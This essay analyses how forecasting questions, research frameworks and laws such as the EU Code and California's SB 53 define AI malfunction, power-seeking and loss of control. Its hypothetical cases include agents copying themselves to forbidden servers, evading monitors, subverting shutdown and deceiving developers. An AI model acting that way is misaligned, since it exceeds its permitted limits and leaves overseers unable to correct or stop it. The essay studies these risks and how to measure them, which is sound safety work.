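An exact repeat of Knight's accident wouldn't count under most of these questions. Knight lost $460 million in 2012, or about $540 million in 2021 dollars, which is well short of $1 billion, and the router probably wasn't AI. A modified repeat would test the wordings better.

Suppose a trading firm worth $20 billion uses an AI agent, built on a large language model, to route its orders. A technician forgets to update one copy of the agent. That copy misinterprets a new setting and sends unwanted orders for 45 minutes, and the firm loses $1.5 billion. As at Knight Capital, staff ignore the warning emails, nobody checks the installation, and no automatic limit blocks the orders.

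The table also includes Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, which stood at 21% with only seven traders. The company must be worth over $10 billion, and the damage must exceed $1 billion, bankrupt the company or halve its market value. The agent must be a large language model or something similar that can execute commands. Under the market's rules, it "doesn't matter how closely the agent was following instructions", as long as nobody meant the instructions to do harm.

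| Question | Exact repeat of Knight | Repeat with an AI agent and a $1.5 billion loss | What decides the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, $1 billion or 100 deaths | NO: the loss is too small | NO, if the judge is strict | The negligence exclusion, because staff failed to monitor the agent |
| Metaculus, $200 billion or 1,000 deaths | NO: the loss is too small | NO | The damage threshold |
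| Manifold, $100 million in 2026 | Unclear: the loss is large enough, but the router followed its code and may not be AI | Probably YES | "Operating as designed", read as the designers' intention |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 deaths | NO: it was a traditional software bug, and the loss is too small | Probably YES | The creator's statement that failing to check the AI still counts |
| Manifold, major company | NO: the router was not a language model | YES | The agent itself sent the orders, and nobody intended harm |

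The AI version meets the runaway criterion at a $1 billion threshold, provided the staff tried to stop the agent. Yet the $1 billion Metaculus question, which has "malfunction" in its title, is the one most likely to exclude this case because of how people behaved. If the question resolved NO because the judge found the firm careless, a reader might wrongly conclude that no AI malfunction had done $1 billion of damage.

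### Other ways to keep out human error

Question writers have tried several alternatives to a general negligence exclusion. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* uses a narrower exclusion, for incidents whose operators knew the risks and ignored them. The AI version of Knight might still count under this rule, since staff who never read the warnings did not know what was in them.

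But the same market requires that the operators could not reasonably have predicted the AI's actions. Fewer accidents will pass that test as people learn more about how AI systems fail. The first agent to delete a database against instructions may surprise everyone, but by the twentieth case a judge could say that any competent operator should have expected it, even if such deletions have become more frequent.

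Another approach is to ask who was at fault. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, which takes its question from the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, requires the AI to be the primary cause and suggests thinking about legal or moral fault. In Knight's case, the firm was held legally responsible and paid the fine. Courts and regulators punish people and companies, not programs, so someone who resolves the question by legal fault may never find an AI system responsible.

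Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* excludes errors by operators, pilots, drivers and users, and it counts incidents involving autonomous equipment only if machine learning was the cause. One commenter objected to the requirement that attribution be direct and unambiguous, writing "No way this is going to resolve yes for anything". This may be too pessimistic, but large accidents rarely have a single cause, and each exclusion gives the judge another reason to answer NO.

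A question can also depend on the AI's conduct alone. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* counts a disaster if most smart people would call the AI's action malicious, reckless or poor judgement, unless it was correctly following an authorised person's orders. A firm's failure to supervise the AI would make no difference. This wording suits an AI agent that makes decisions, but it is awkward to apply to a program like Power Peg, which could not exercise judgement.

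The test in the major-company market is easier to apply. The agent itself must take the action that does the damage. Damage from an agent's faulty code counts if the agent installs the code on its own, but not if a person approves and installs it. A judge can usually settle this from a record of who installed what, without deciding whether anyone was careless. But the test ignores how carefully the person checked the code, so a question that would otherwise resolve YES would resolve NO if a tired engineer clicked "approve" on the agent's hundredth change of the day.

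Two questions may serve the 2021 commenter's purpose better than one. An author could ask about AI malfunctions with and without the negligence exclusion, keeping the threshold and deadline the same. The gap between the two forecasts would be the probability that every qualifying accident before the deadline involves negligence. A gap close to zero would suggest either that forecasters expect at least one accident despite careful supervision, or that they don't expect the judge to enforce the exclusion.

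## A forecasting question that requires power-seeking behaviour

Judges of the malfunction questions on Metaculus and Manifold can end up arguing about whether people were careless. A question writer can avoid this by asking what the AI system did and how its makers reacted. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), published for the Forecasting Research Institute, includes a question of this kind, called the "power-seeking behavior warning shot" (code ZA50). A warning shot is an event, short of catastrophe, that alerts people to a danger.

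### What ZA50 requires

ZA50 resolves YES if, by 2050, AI developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that they created, after it has shown at least one behaviour from a list. They may do this by choice or because a regulator forces them to. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop. The list covers a system that autonomously does any of the following:

- takes a large amount of computing power
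- opens a bank account or crypto wallet, or takes control of one
- tries to manipulate people into acting for it
- gets into the control system of a factory or of infrastructure
- acquires weapons, seizes control of them or interferes with them
- takes steps to spread itself, or to get around attempts by its developers or users to restrict it
- hacks or carries out cyberattacks

The $5 million is the cost of developing the AI, as the study's full text makes clear. It is easy to misread as the cost of the shutdown because the summary speaks of disabling "an AI (costing >$5M)". For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues mention AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that cost an estimated $35 million to train in 2017. The threshold therefore excludes small experiments but not the leading companies' models.

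The question began as a short prompt from an expert, about conflicts "that cause you to shut down AI system". The question writers turned this into two things that a judge can look for. The first is an act that a power-seeking system might well commit, and the second is a decision by its developers to try to scrap it. Developers know the system better than any judge and don't like to scrap expensive products, so if they try to, the system's behaviour was probably serious.

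ZA50 differs slightly from the defiance criterion, because most of the listed behaviours count even if nobody had forbidden them, and none requires a judge to decide what the system wanted. It is further from the runaway criterion, because it requires no harm and the developers' attempt to stop the system may succeed at once.

### Where behaviour is a poor guide to motive

Suppose a faulty AI agent that manages a company's computing orders the same servers again whenever it doesn't receive a confirmation. By morning it has rented 10,000 of them, and its developers shut it down. ZA50 could resolve YES, even though the agent, like Knight Capital's router, was not seeking power. If a similar fault made an AI agent buy billions of dollars of shares, ZA50 would resolve NO, because shares are not on the list.

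The word "autonomously" doesn't exclude the server fault. It could mean that nobody told the system to do what it did, or only that nobody approved each step. The second meaning covers even permitted behaviour, such as hacking by an AI agent that a bank uses to test its own security.

ZA50 also requires only that the developers act *after* the behaviour, not because of it. If they retired the security agent two years later to make room for a newer model, a judge who read the rules literally could resolve the question YES. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* has "due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior" in its title, but its rules still use the word "after".

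The shutdown can also cost the developers very little, because the $5 million threshold applies to what they spent on the system, not what they lose by disabling it. The text doesn't specify whether "AI system" means the model or one running copy of it. An engineer can end one copy in a second and start another a minute later, so ending a copy would be only weak evidence that something was wrong. Withdrawing the model from use would be much stronger evidence. The threshold also excludes a system that cost $2 million, however dangerous it turned out to be.

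The developers might instead do nothing, or respond more mildly. A company whose model hacks its way out of a test could add a filter, retrain the model and go on selling it, in which case ZA50 would probably resolve NO. It would also resolve NO if the developers never noticed the behaviour, or if the system had spread so far that they saw no point in trying to stop it. A customer who switches off a rented model doesn't count either, since the customer didn't create it.

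A YES resolution therefore means both that an AI system did something alarming and that its developers responded. A forecaster could reasonably find the first worrying and the second reassuring.

Another question from the study, ZD30, leaves the judgement about motive to investigators. Its prompt described a deployed system that does something bad or deceptive, where "fault analysis says it wasn't a mistake". The final question can resolve YES in three ways by 2030:

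1. A system from one of the top three AI labs takes an unintended action, and an official or company inquiry reports that it acted deceptively, or may have done.
2. Such a system causes at least $10,000 of damage, and an expert panel concludes that it was hiding its plan or deceiving people about it.
3. A top lab publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively.

This leaves the hardest part to people who may have the logs. But if an inquiry finds that the system "may have" deceived someone, it has not ruled out a mistake. The third route also depends on what a company chooses to publish.

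Sometimes the question writers dropped the motive altogether. One expert was worried about misaligned systems whose deceptive behaviour kills people or costs a lot of money, while politicians take little interest. The resulting question, JL50, requires AI to kill at least 200 people or do at least $2 billion of damage in one event, and to do so again at least two years later. The expert had described something close to defiance, but the question is mostly about harm, so two software accidents would be enough to satisfy it.

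### How the study produced and rated its questions

The interviewers spoke to 24 people, 21 experts and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. They then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a given year and would raise this probability a lot if they happened. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of the best questions came from their interview. The team turned the answers into 75 questions but, as the appendix shows, never finished writing some of them.

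Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and later about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. Eleven experts also rated questions from the shortlist, but each saw only a random selection, so no question had more than six expert ratings.

Initially, the experts gave extinction from AI a probability of 16.8% on average, and the superforecasters 0.25%. The study recruited experts who were worried about AI and superforecasters who were not, so a difference between the groups could reflect their views on AI as much as their forecasting skill.

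The ratings measure value of information, the expected shift in a forecaster's belief about a larger question. Let *U* be extinction from AI by 2100 and *c* a YES on the smaller question. The forecaster gives P(*U*), P(*c*) and P(*U*|*c*), the probability of extinction if the answer is YES. The probability of extinction after a NO follows from these:

P(*U*|not *c*) = [P(*U*) − P(*c*) × P(*U*|*c*)] / [1 − P(*c*)]

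The value of information is then

VOI = P(*c*) × KL(P(*U*|*c*), P(*U*)) + [1 − P(*c*)] × KL(P(*U*|not *c*), P(*U*))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability *q* is from an old one *p*:

KL(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% probability. She thinks a warning shot has a 20% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 2%. Without it, her estimate would fall to (0.01 − 0.2 × 0.02)/0.8 = 0.75%. The divergence is about 0.00391 if the warning shot happens and 0.00035 if it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.00391 + 0.8 × 0.00035 ≈ 0.00106.

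That number means little by itself, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the value of being told for certain whether extinction will happen, which is the most the forecaster could learn. With *p* = P(*U*), this maximum is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), or about 0.0560 for a forecaster whose estimate is 1%. Her warning shot, which has a one-in-five chance of happening and would double her estimate, scores 0.00106/0.0560 ≈ 1.9% of the maximum.

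A question about a terrible event can score zero if its answer wouldn't change a forecaster's probability of an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a forecaster who sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people by 2030. Her probability of an AI catastrophe is 3% whether or not the attack happens.

### Comparing the scores

ZA50 scored 1.59% of the maximum with the superforecasters. Two questions about large-scale harm scored higher. CX30 concerns "administrative disempowerment", and CX50 concerns mass deaths followed by an ineffectual response.

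| | ZA50: power-seeking | CX30: administrative disempowerment | CX50: mass deaths, ineffectual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2050 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Requires the system to have a goal | No, but lists behaviour that suggests one | No | No |
| Superforecasters' probability of YES | 38% | 16% | 6% |
| Superforecasters' average change in extinction estimate after YES | 2.4 times | 13 times | 23 times |
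| Superforecasters' mean score | 1.59% | 3.55% | 6.34% |
| Experts' mean score | 3.00% | 1.26% | Not rated |

CX30 resolves YES if AI systems shut a large part of a country's population out of some area of life. Examples include freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year, keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. Similar clauses cover internet access, housing and jobs. The systems don't need to have a goal or malfunction. If a government ordered an AI system to ban 4% of its residents from travelling and the system complied, CX30 would resolve YES even though the government had full control of the system. A commenter on Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* objected that the criteria were far from what most people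 would understand by the title, which sounded more like an AI taking over a national government.

CX50 requires AI systems to cause more than a million deaths within a year. An expert panel must find that the people nominally in charge, if there were any, did not intend the deaths. A panel must also find, within two years, that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster in the following three years by less than 10%. Either a runaway malfunction or a rebellion could meet these conditions, and the question does not require anyone to have tried to halt the systems.

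The scores are weak evidence that harm is more informative than motive. Neither of the higher-scoring questions requires the AI to have a goal, but McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions' mean scores after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Most of CX30's lead comes from one superforecaster, who gave it a 0.5% chance of happening but would have raised their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it did. With these numbers, the formula gives a score of 25%, as the study reports. The other seven ratings average about 0.5%, which is below ZA50's score. The same superforecaster's one-minute forecast two months earlier had implied a score of 1.8%.

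CX50's mean is also high because of one extreme rating out of only seven. To choose its shortlist, the team ranked questions by the superforecasters' median answer, which a single extreme answer hardly affects. ZA50 came first among the questions with later deadlines. CX50 didn't make the shortlist, and the superforecasters rated it fully only in a later survey. McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean for the final scores, arguing that an outlier in a small sample may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is possible, but nobody can tell from one person's rating how large the faction is.

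The questions also differ in too many ways at once. A million deaths would alarm people whatever the cause, whereas ZA50 could resolve YES if an engineer switched off a model that had opened a bank account. CX50 also includes a failed response, so part of its score may reflect what forecasters would learn about governments. CX30's deadline is 20 years earlier than the others', and the same event might be more alarming if it happened sooner.

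Most of the ratings also date from July 2023, and the value of information depends on how likely the event seems at the time. In October 2024, 12 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* gave ZA50 a 70% chance. In May 2025, the Manifold version stood at 66% with eight traders. The more likely a YES seems, the less people can learn from one. If a forecaster with a 1% extinction estimate came to think ZA50 was 90% likely, a YES could raise her estimate to no more than 0.01/0.9 ≈ 1.1%.

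### Informative to whom?

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account of the institute's 2023 debate between worried participants and sceptics. The sceptics ranked harmful power-seeking high, alongside the development of lethal technologies, which seems to support questions like ZA50.

However, this is not independent support for ZA50, because all eight superforecasters who rated it had taken part in the debate on the sceptical side a couple of months earlier. The two studies mostly show that the same few people gave fairly consistent answers.

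The sceptics also wanted to see *harmful* power-seeking, which ZA50 doesn't require. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that ZA50 fitted poorly with the superforecasters' general preference for questions about concrete harm. An event that combines power-seeking with serious harm, such as an AI system evading its operators and doing serious damage before they can stop it, may therefore move sceptics more than either would alone. It would also be rarer, which would lower its value of information.

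People who were already worried found other questions informative. Their highest-ranked questions tended to be about AI alignment and alignment research, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Conditional Trees*, the experts' top question, which scored 14.7%, was whether the world would still have no aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070. This term means a broadly capable AI system that experts trust to pursue what people intend. The experts also rated ZA50 above CX30, while the superforecasters did the opposite. A NO on ZA50, meaning no such warning shot by 2050, would lower the experts' average estimate of extinction risk to about 0.6 times its current level.

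A question writer who wants the most informative criterion therefore has to decide whose beliefs the answer should change, and about what. Both studies measured how informative questions were about human catastrophe by 2100. For predicting how often automated systems will cause blackouts, a count of runaway accidents would be far more useful than a report that a model had tried to copy itself.

A YES under the combined criterion is ambiguous, which can also make the question less informative. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a forecaster gives defiance a 5% chance and the combined criterion 33%. Her extinction estimate is 1%, and an act of defiance would raise it to 5%. She thinks that without defiance, extinction is equally likely whether or not a runaway accident happens. By the study's formula, a question about defiance alone scores about 4.1% of the maximum for her, and the combined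 question only about 0.8%. The size of the loss depends on her assumption about accidents, but she can never learn more from the combined answer than from separate answers about defiance and accidents.

The most helpful comparison would give the same people two questions with the same deadline and level of harm, one requiring defiance and the other a malfunction without defiance. Nobody has made this comparison yet, though McCaslin and colleagues had some of the material for it. One of their experts suggested asking about a large AI accident, and McCaslin and colleagues judged that the $1 billion Metaculus malfunction question fully captured this idea. But the superforecasters did not rate either that question or the expert's version at length.

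## How laws and official reports define loss of control

A question writer can borrow a definition of loss of control from a law or an official report. Lawyers and scientists have argued over the wording, and forecasters can look it up. But the drafters were deciding what companies should test for and report, or which dangers governments should prepare for, and did not need a rule that would settle a question by a certain date. Read literally, one of their definitions covers things that chatbots do every day, and another covers an event that might kill the person who has to resolve the question.

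### Losing control, and being unable to regain it

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the companies behind the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, describes one way to fulfil them. Companies that sign the code agree to assess four specified risks, including loss of control, the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

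This wording is neutral about causes. It covers both a model that resists being shut down and one that nobody can shut down because of a software fault, so it is closer to the runaway criterion than to the defiance criterion. But it does not require any harm, or any attempt to stop the model. The next sentence of the Code lists things from which the risk "may emerge", including misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking. Read alone, these examples suggest defiance, but "may" leaves room for other causes, and a longer list of possible risk sources in the same appendix includes "lack of performance reliability".

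Stix and colleagues give a second example that, like the coding agent that wiped a company's database, meets this definition on a literal reading. OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. However, they don't think the Code should cover either case. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One of the Code's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, supports this view. Under that recital, readers in doubt should interpret the list of risks in light of how probable and severe the harm is. If a forecasting question quotes only the definition, a judge could therefore resolve it YES over one deleted database, even though it should resolve NO under the Code as a whole.

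The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, uses a stricter test. It defines loss of control as at least one general-purpose AI system operating beyond anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Any cause again qualifies, but the condition about regaining control excludes most events that would meet the runaway or the defiance criterion. A trading program that staff unplug after 45 minutes doesn't count, and neither does an agent that copies itself to a forbidden server and runs there until engineers shut it down.

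Requiring that there be no clear way to regain control makes sense in a report about severe risks, whose readers need to distinguish disasters that people can repair from those they can't. The requirement works less well in a forecasting question, because the answer depends on when the judge checks. Engineers may see no way to regain control at noon and find one three hours later. If they never find one, the outcome could be as bad as human extinction, in which case nobody could resolve the question.

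The report's second edition appeared in 2026. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites it and three other works for a slightly different condition, that regaining control is "highly difficult or impossible". Because that phrase summarises four sources, a question writer should copy the wording from the second edition itself. The difference could matter if, for example, a company could stop a system only by switching off half its data centres. The company would have a clear path to regaining control, but following it would be very difficult.

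The report also distinguishes between active and passive loss of control, as summarised in the safety-engineering study *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). In *active* loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control. In *passive* loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, for whatever reason. The active kind resembles defiance, although a system could undermine control without breaking any explicit instruction. The passive kind meets the criterion for neither runaway automation nor defiance, since nobody tries to stop the system and it need not disobey anyone.

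### Seven clauses joined by "or"

On 29 September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that refused. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of seven things.

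| Clause | What the AI system does | Events this lets in |
|---|---|---|
| A | Behaves contrary to its instructions or programming | Disobedience of any kind, including by mistake |
| B | Deviates from rules that people established | The same, including a robot that crosses a forbidden line because its camera failed |
| C | Alters operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation | Defiance, but also a faulty update that overwrites a safety setting |
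| D | Operates beyond the scope that people intended | Almost any runaway malfunction |
| E | Pursues goals that differ from the intended ones | Misalignment, even if nobody had forbidden the behaviour |
| F | Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | The clearest cases of defiance |
| G | Otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity" | Large-scale harm from other causes |

The list includes both malfunctions and defiance, but it is much broader than a combined criterion. No clause requires that operators tried to stop the system, and only clause G mentions harm. Under clause A, a shop's chatbot that offers a discount after being told not to is a loss-of-control scenario, so a question that used this definition would resolve YES on the day it opened.

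A chatbot's discount is hard to exclude from the definition. A judge might narrow the definition by reading "otherwise" in clause G to imply that clauses A to F are also meant as examples of unpredictable behaviour that harms humanity. But that reading would rest on one word, and the drafters mentioned harm in only one of the seven clauses.

The breadth is less of a problem for the bill's own purpose of collecting data on how likely such incidents are. A forecasting question resolves only once, but a tester who records too many minor failures can sort them later.

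The bill defines "scheming behavior" separately, as behaviour intended to deceive the system's designers or operators. Loss-of-control scenarios, scheming and attempts at either all count as an "adverse AI incident". If an agent tries to disable its off switch and fails, clause F doesn't apply because the agent hasn't subverted the switch, although it has probably broken a rule and met clause B. Question writers who want to include failed attempts could use "adverse AI incident" instead, but that term also covers other events, including threats to critical infrastructure and a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets".

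As of June 2026, the legislative tracker wtfvote.us listed no action on the bill since its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse. Question writers can still use its wording, but no agency will be applying it.

### Harm and deception as separate incidents

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the same day that Hawley introduced the federal bill, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law creates a system for reporting "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

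The statute, as reproduced by the legal publisher Counsel Stack, treats loss of control and deception as separate incidents. The first is "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The second is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

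Listing the two incidents separately avoids the ambiguity of a combined question. The first depends on an outcome, while the second depends on what the model did and the purpose of its deception, so the second can count even if nobody is hurt.

SB 53 defines terms such as "affiliate", "property" and "model weight", but not "loss of control", so a forecasting question about "loss of control as defined in SB 53" refers to a definition that doesn't exist. If a frontier model running a hospital's drug pumps gave a patient the wrong dose, the question's judge would have to decide whether the hospital had lost control of the model or the model had made a mistake.

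The injury condition also excludes purely financial disasters. These can still count as a critical safety incident by another route, if harm results from a "catastrophic risk". That requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
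- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The statute covers an accident that injures one person but not an accident that only destroys money, however much. It therefore doesn't cover a trading agent that loses $1.5 billion because it misread a setting. Legislators may have drawn the line at injury because it is a clearer trigger for a legal duty than a judgement about whether someone was in control.

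The July 2026 text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US House bill, has similar entries, but the one for loss of control reads only "Loss of control of such model". It has no injury condition, so whether an event qualifies depends on what "loss of control" means. The bill is not law and its sponsor has since revised it, so a question that borrows from it should give the date of the text.

The next table compares the texts and applies them to two imaginary cases from earlier. In the first, a trading agent, assumed here to be built on a frontier model, loses $1.5 billion in 45 minutes before staff stop it. In the second, an agent copies itself to a forbidden server, where engineers shut it down within a minute.

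| Text | What it requires | Closest criterion | Trading agent | Self-copying agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (European Commission) | People can't "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Runaway, but without a harm threshold | YES if read literally; doubtful if the impact must be systemic | YES if read literally; NO if the impact must be systemic |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Outside anyone's control, with "no clear path" back | Neither | NO: staff regained control | NO: engineers regained control |
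| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (U.S. Congress) | Any one of seven behaviours | Combined, but broader | YES, under clause D | YES, under clauses A and B |
| SB 53, loss of control (Counsel Stack) | Death or bodily injury | Runaway, with "loss of control" undefined | NO: nobody was hurt | NO: nobody was hurt |
| SB 53, deception (Counsel Stack) | Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls | Defiance | NO | Only if it deceived its developer and showed a greater risk of catastrophe |

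### How much damage makes it a loss of control?

Stix and colleagues tried to settle how serious an event must be by studying what other authors had in mind. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, they reviewed 130 works on the risks of AI and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. From these they derived three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
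- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. Deviation is one of the scheme's degrees but does not count as loss of control. The boundary is about $1.4 billion. It comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and is adjusted for inflation. The deleted database, the Operator purchase and Knight's accident are all deviations. Knight's accident cost less than half of the original $1 billion.

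The threshold is useful because a judge can check whether an event meets it, but the evidence for this particular figure is weak. The same government assessment set a threshold of $100 million for floods, hurricanes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and Stix and colleagues chose the highest figure. Their 12 scenarios don't help to choose between the two, because even the least expensive would cost about $30 billion, so all of them would also exceed a threshold of $100 million or $10 billion. People who write about AI catastrophes also have little reason to describe a deleted database, so its absence from their scenarios doesn't show that they wouldn't consider it a loss of control.

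The dollar figure also has to represent both severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, reasoning that harm that lasts longer usually costs more. But a faulty agent could lose $2 billion in ten minutes and then stop at the first command. Its cost would make this a bounded loss of control, even though it would be easy to contain under the verbal definition. An agent that spread to thousands of home computers and only wasted a little electricity could be nearly impossible to remove but cost little. Stix and colleagues warn that none of their boundaries is exact, so a question that borrows them should specify whether to classify events by the verbal definition or the dollar figure.

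### Does something have to break?

The *Playbook* also contains an argument about causes. In outline, it has four steps:

1. People will give advanced AI systems more access and permissions because it is profitable, or the systems will acquire them on their own. Eventually a system will have enough of both, and enough capability, to cause a loss of control if something sets it off. Stix and colleagues call this a "state of vulnerability" and compare it to sitting on a powder keg.
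2. The spark has to be a malfunction, which is either misalignment or a pure malfunction.
3. Researchers may fail to solve misalignment, and pure malfunctions would remain possible even if they succeeded.
4. Loss of control will therefore probably occur at some point, unless people keep the system contained indefinitely.

Their example of a pure malfunction is a minor one. When users asked the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 about a certain rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. The error served no goal. An equally obscure fault in a system that controls a power grid could do much more damage.

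The fourth step depends on how the risk changes over time. Stix and colleagues describe each deployment of a system as "a roll of the dice". If each deployment has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of causing a loss of control, the chance of at least one in 1,000 deployments is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, and it approaches certainty as deployments continue. But if the chance is 1% in the first year and halves every year as safeguards improve, the total never exceeds 2%. The conclusion that loss of control will eventually happen therefore follows only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough to prevent it. The argument also doesn't give a date, which a forecaster needs.

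The second step's claim that malfunction is *necessary* matters more for definitions. Stix and colleagues base their malfunction category on the two official texts. The EU Code lists misalignment as a possible source of loss of control, and the International AI Safety Report discusses loss of control under the heading of risks from malfunctions. A chapter heading is weak evidence that only malfunction can cause loss of control, especially when the same report recognises passive loss of control.

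Suppose a national health service lets an AI system divide its budget among hospitals. Officials check every decision at first, then fewer as the system does well. After ten years, nobody on the staff knows how to divide the budget. Then a new government wants to move money from surgery to mental health. The officials can't work out how to change the system's priorities without unwanted side effects, and if they switch it off, hospitals will go unpaid for months. The officials have lost much of their ability to direct the system, even though it has always worked as its designers intended.

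The officials already can't steer the budget. Stix and colleagues could reply that the officials have only created a state of vulnerability, like the powder keg in their comparison, and that the loss of control will come later, when something goes wrong. But then "loss of control" would refer to the resulting disaster rather than to the officials' inability to steer.

They could also say that the system is now misaligned, because it pursues priorities that the government doesn't want. But in this example, only the government's objectives changed. If every unwanted result counts as misalignment, then the claim that loss of control requires a malfunction is true only by definition.

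They limit their own claim by excluding human disempowerment, in a footnote, as too uncertain for their method. They also acknowledge that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" in which nobody can say when control was lost. Their argument gives good reason to think that solving misalignment would not be enough to prevent loss of control, but it doesn't show that preventing every malfunction would be enough.

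The health service example also shows a gap in the combined criterion. A question that counts both runaway accidents and defiance would still resolve NO, because the officials never tried and failed to stop a harmful process, and the system never broke an order. To cover passive loss of control, a question would have to be about what people do, such as whether the health service has set a budget without the system in the past two years. A judge could check that, and the answer would change long before anything went wrong.

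### Motives and safety constraints

Two recent research frameworks have different purposes and define loss of control very differently. In one, Huang and colleagues try to predict which AI models are likely to escape control. They distinguish loss of control from ordinary technical failure and divide the risk into three factors: a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. This approach draws partly on a well-known theory in criminology, which explains crime as a motivated offender finding an unguarded opportunity.

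They test models on 29 tasks, combine the results into a score between 0 and 1 for each factor, and multiply the three:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

The formula multiplies the scores, so a zero on any factor makes the total zero. A highly capable system with a dangerous fault but no misaligned motive would score 0 × 1 × 1 = 0, so the formula excludes pure malfunctions. It is also stricter than the defiance criterion, which doesn't require a system to evade monitoring.

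It is looser in one respect, because "motive" includes sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek people's approval even at the expense of truth or safety. That tendency is nearly the opposite of defiance. Sycophancy and a bias in favour of AI were the two most pronounced motives among the models tested.

Overall scores for current models ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. These are not probabilities, and a model that scored 0.5 on every factor would total only 0.125. To check whether the scores predict failures, Huang and colleagues tested 13 models on 400 simulated cases. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 between a model's score and its average failure rate. For individual combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57.

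That is encouraging, but the simulations share the framework's assumptions. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed a harmful task *and* evaded a monitor, so a high score for capability and evasion should predict failure almost by design. In one published example, the model's instructions included hiding a copy of malicious code. If an operator supplies the motive, it's unclear whether the model is defying anyone. The simulations included no accidents without a motive, so they can't show whether excluding such accidents makes the definition more useful.

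Barrett and colleagues use STAMP, a safety-engineering method, and its hazard-analysis technique, STPA, which engineers developed for complex systems in safety-critical industries. In this approach, loss of control means that a system has gone outside its stated safety constraints. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then maps who or what controls each part of the system, and then looks for control actions that could be unsafe.

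Suppose an AI system balances supply and demand on a power grid, and human operators can disconnect it. The operators' control can fail in four ways. They might disconnect the system too late, disconnect it when it is working properly, keep it disconnected for the wrong length of time, or never disconnect it when they need to. The analyst identifies these failures before looking for their causes. The AI might have goals of its own and ignore the command, or it might act faster than the operators can react. The operators might overestimate the system's abilities, or have relaxed a safety rule after several lucky years.

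They might also be unwilling to disconnect it because too many people depend on it. That is close to passive loss of control. Barrett and colleagues' definition covers this case because it includes hazards that arise even when every part works as intended.

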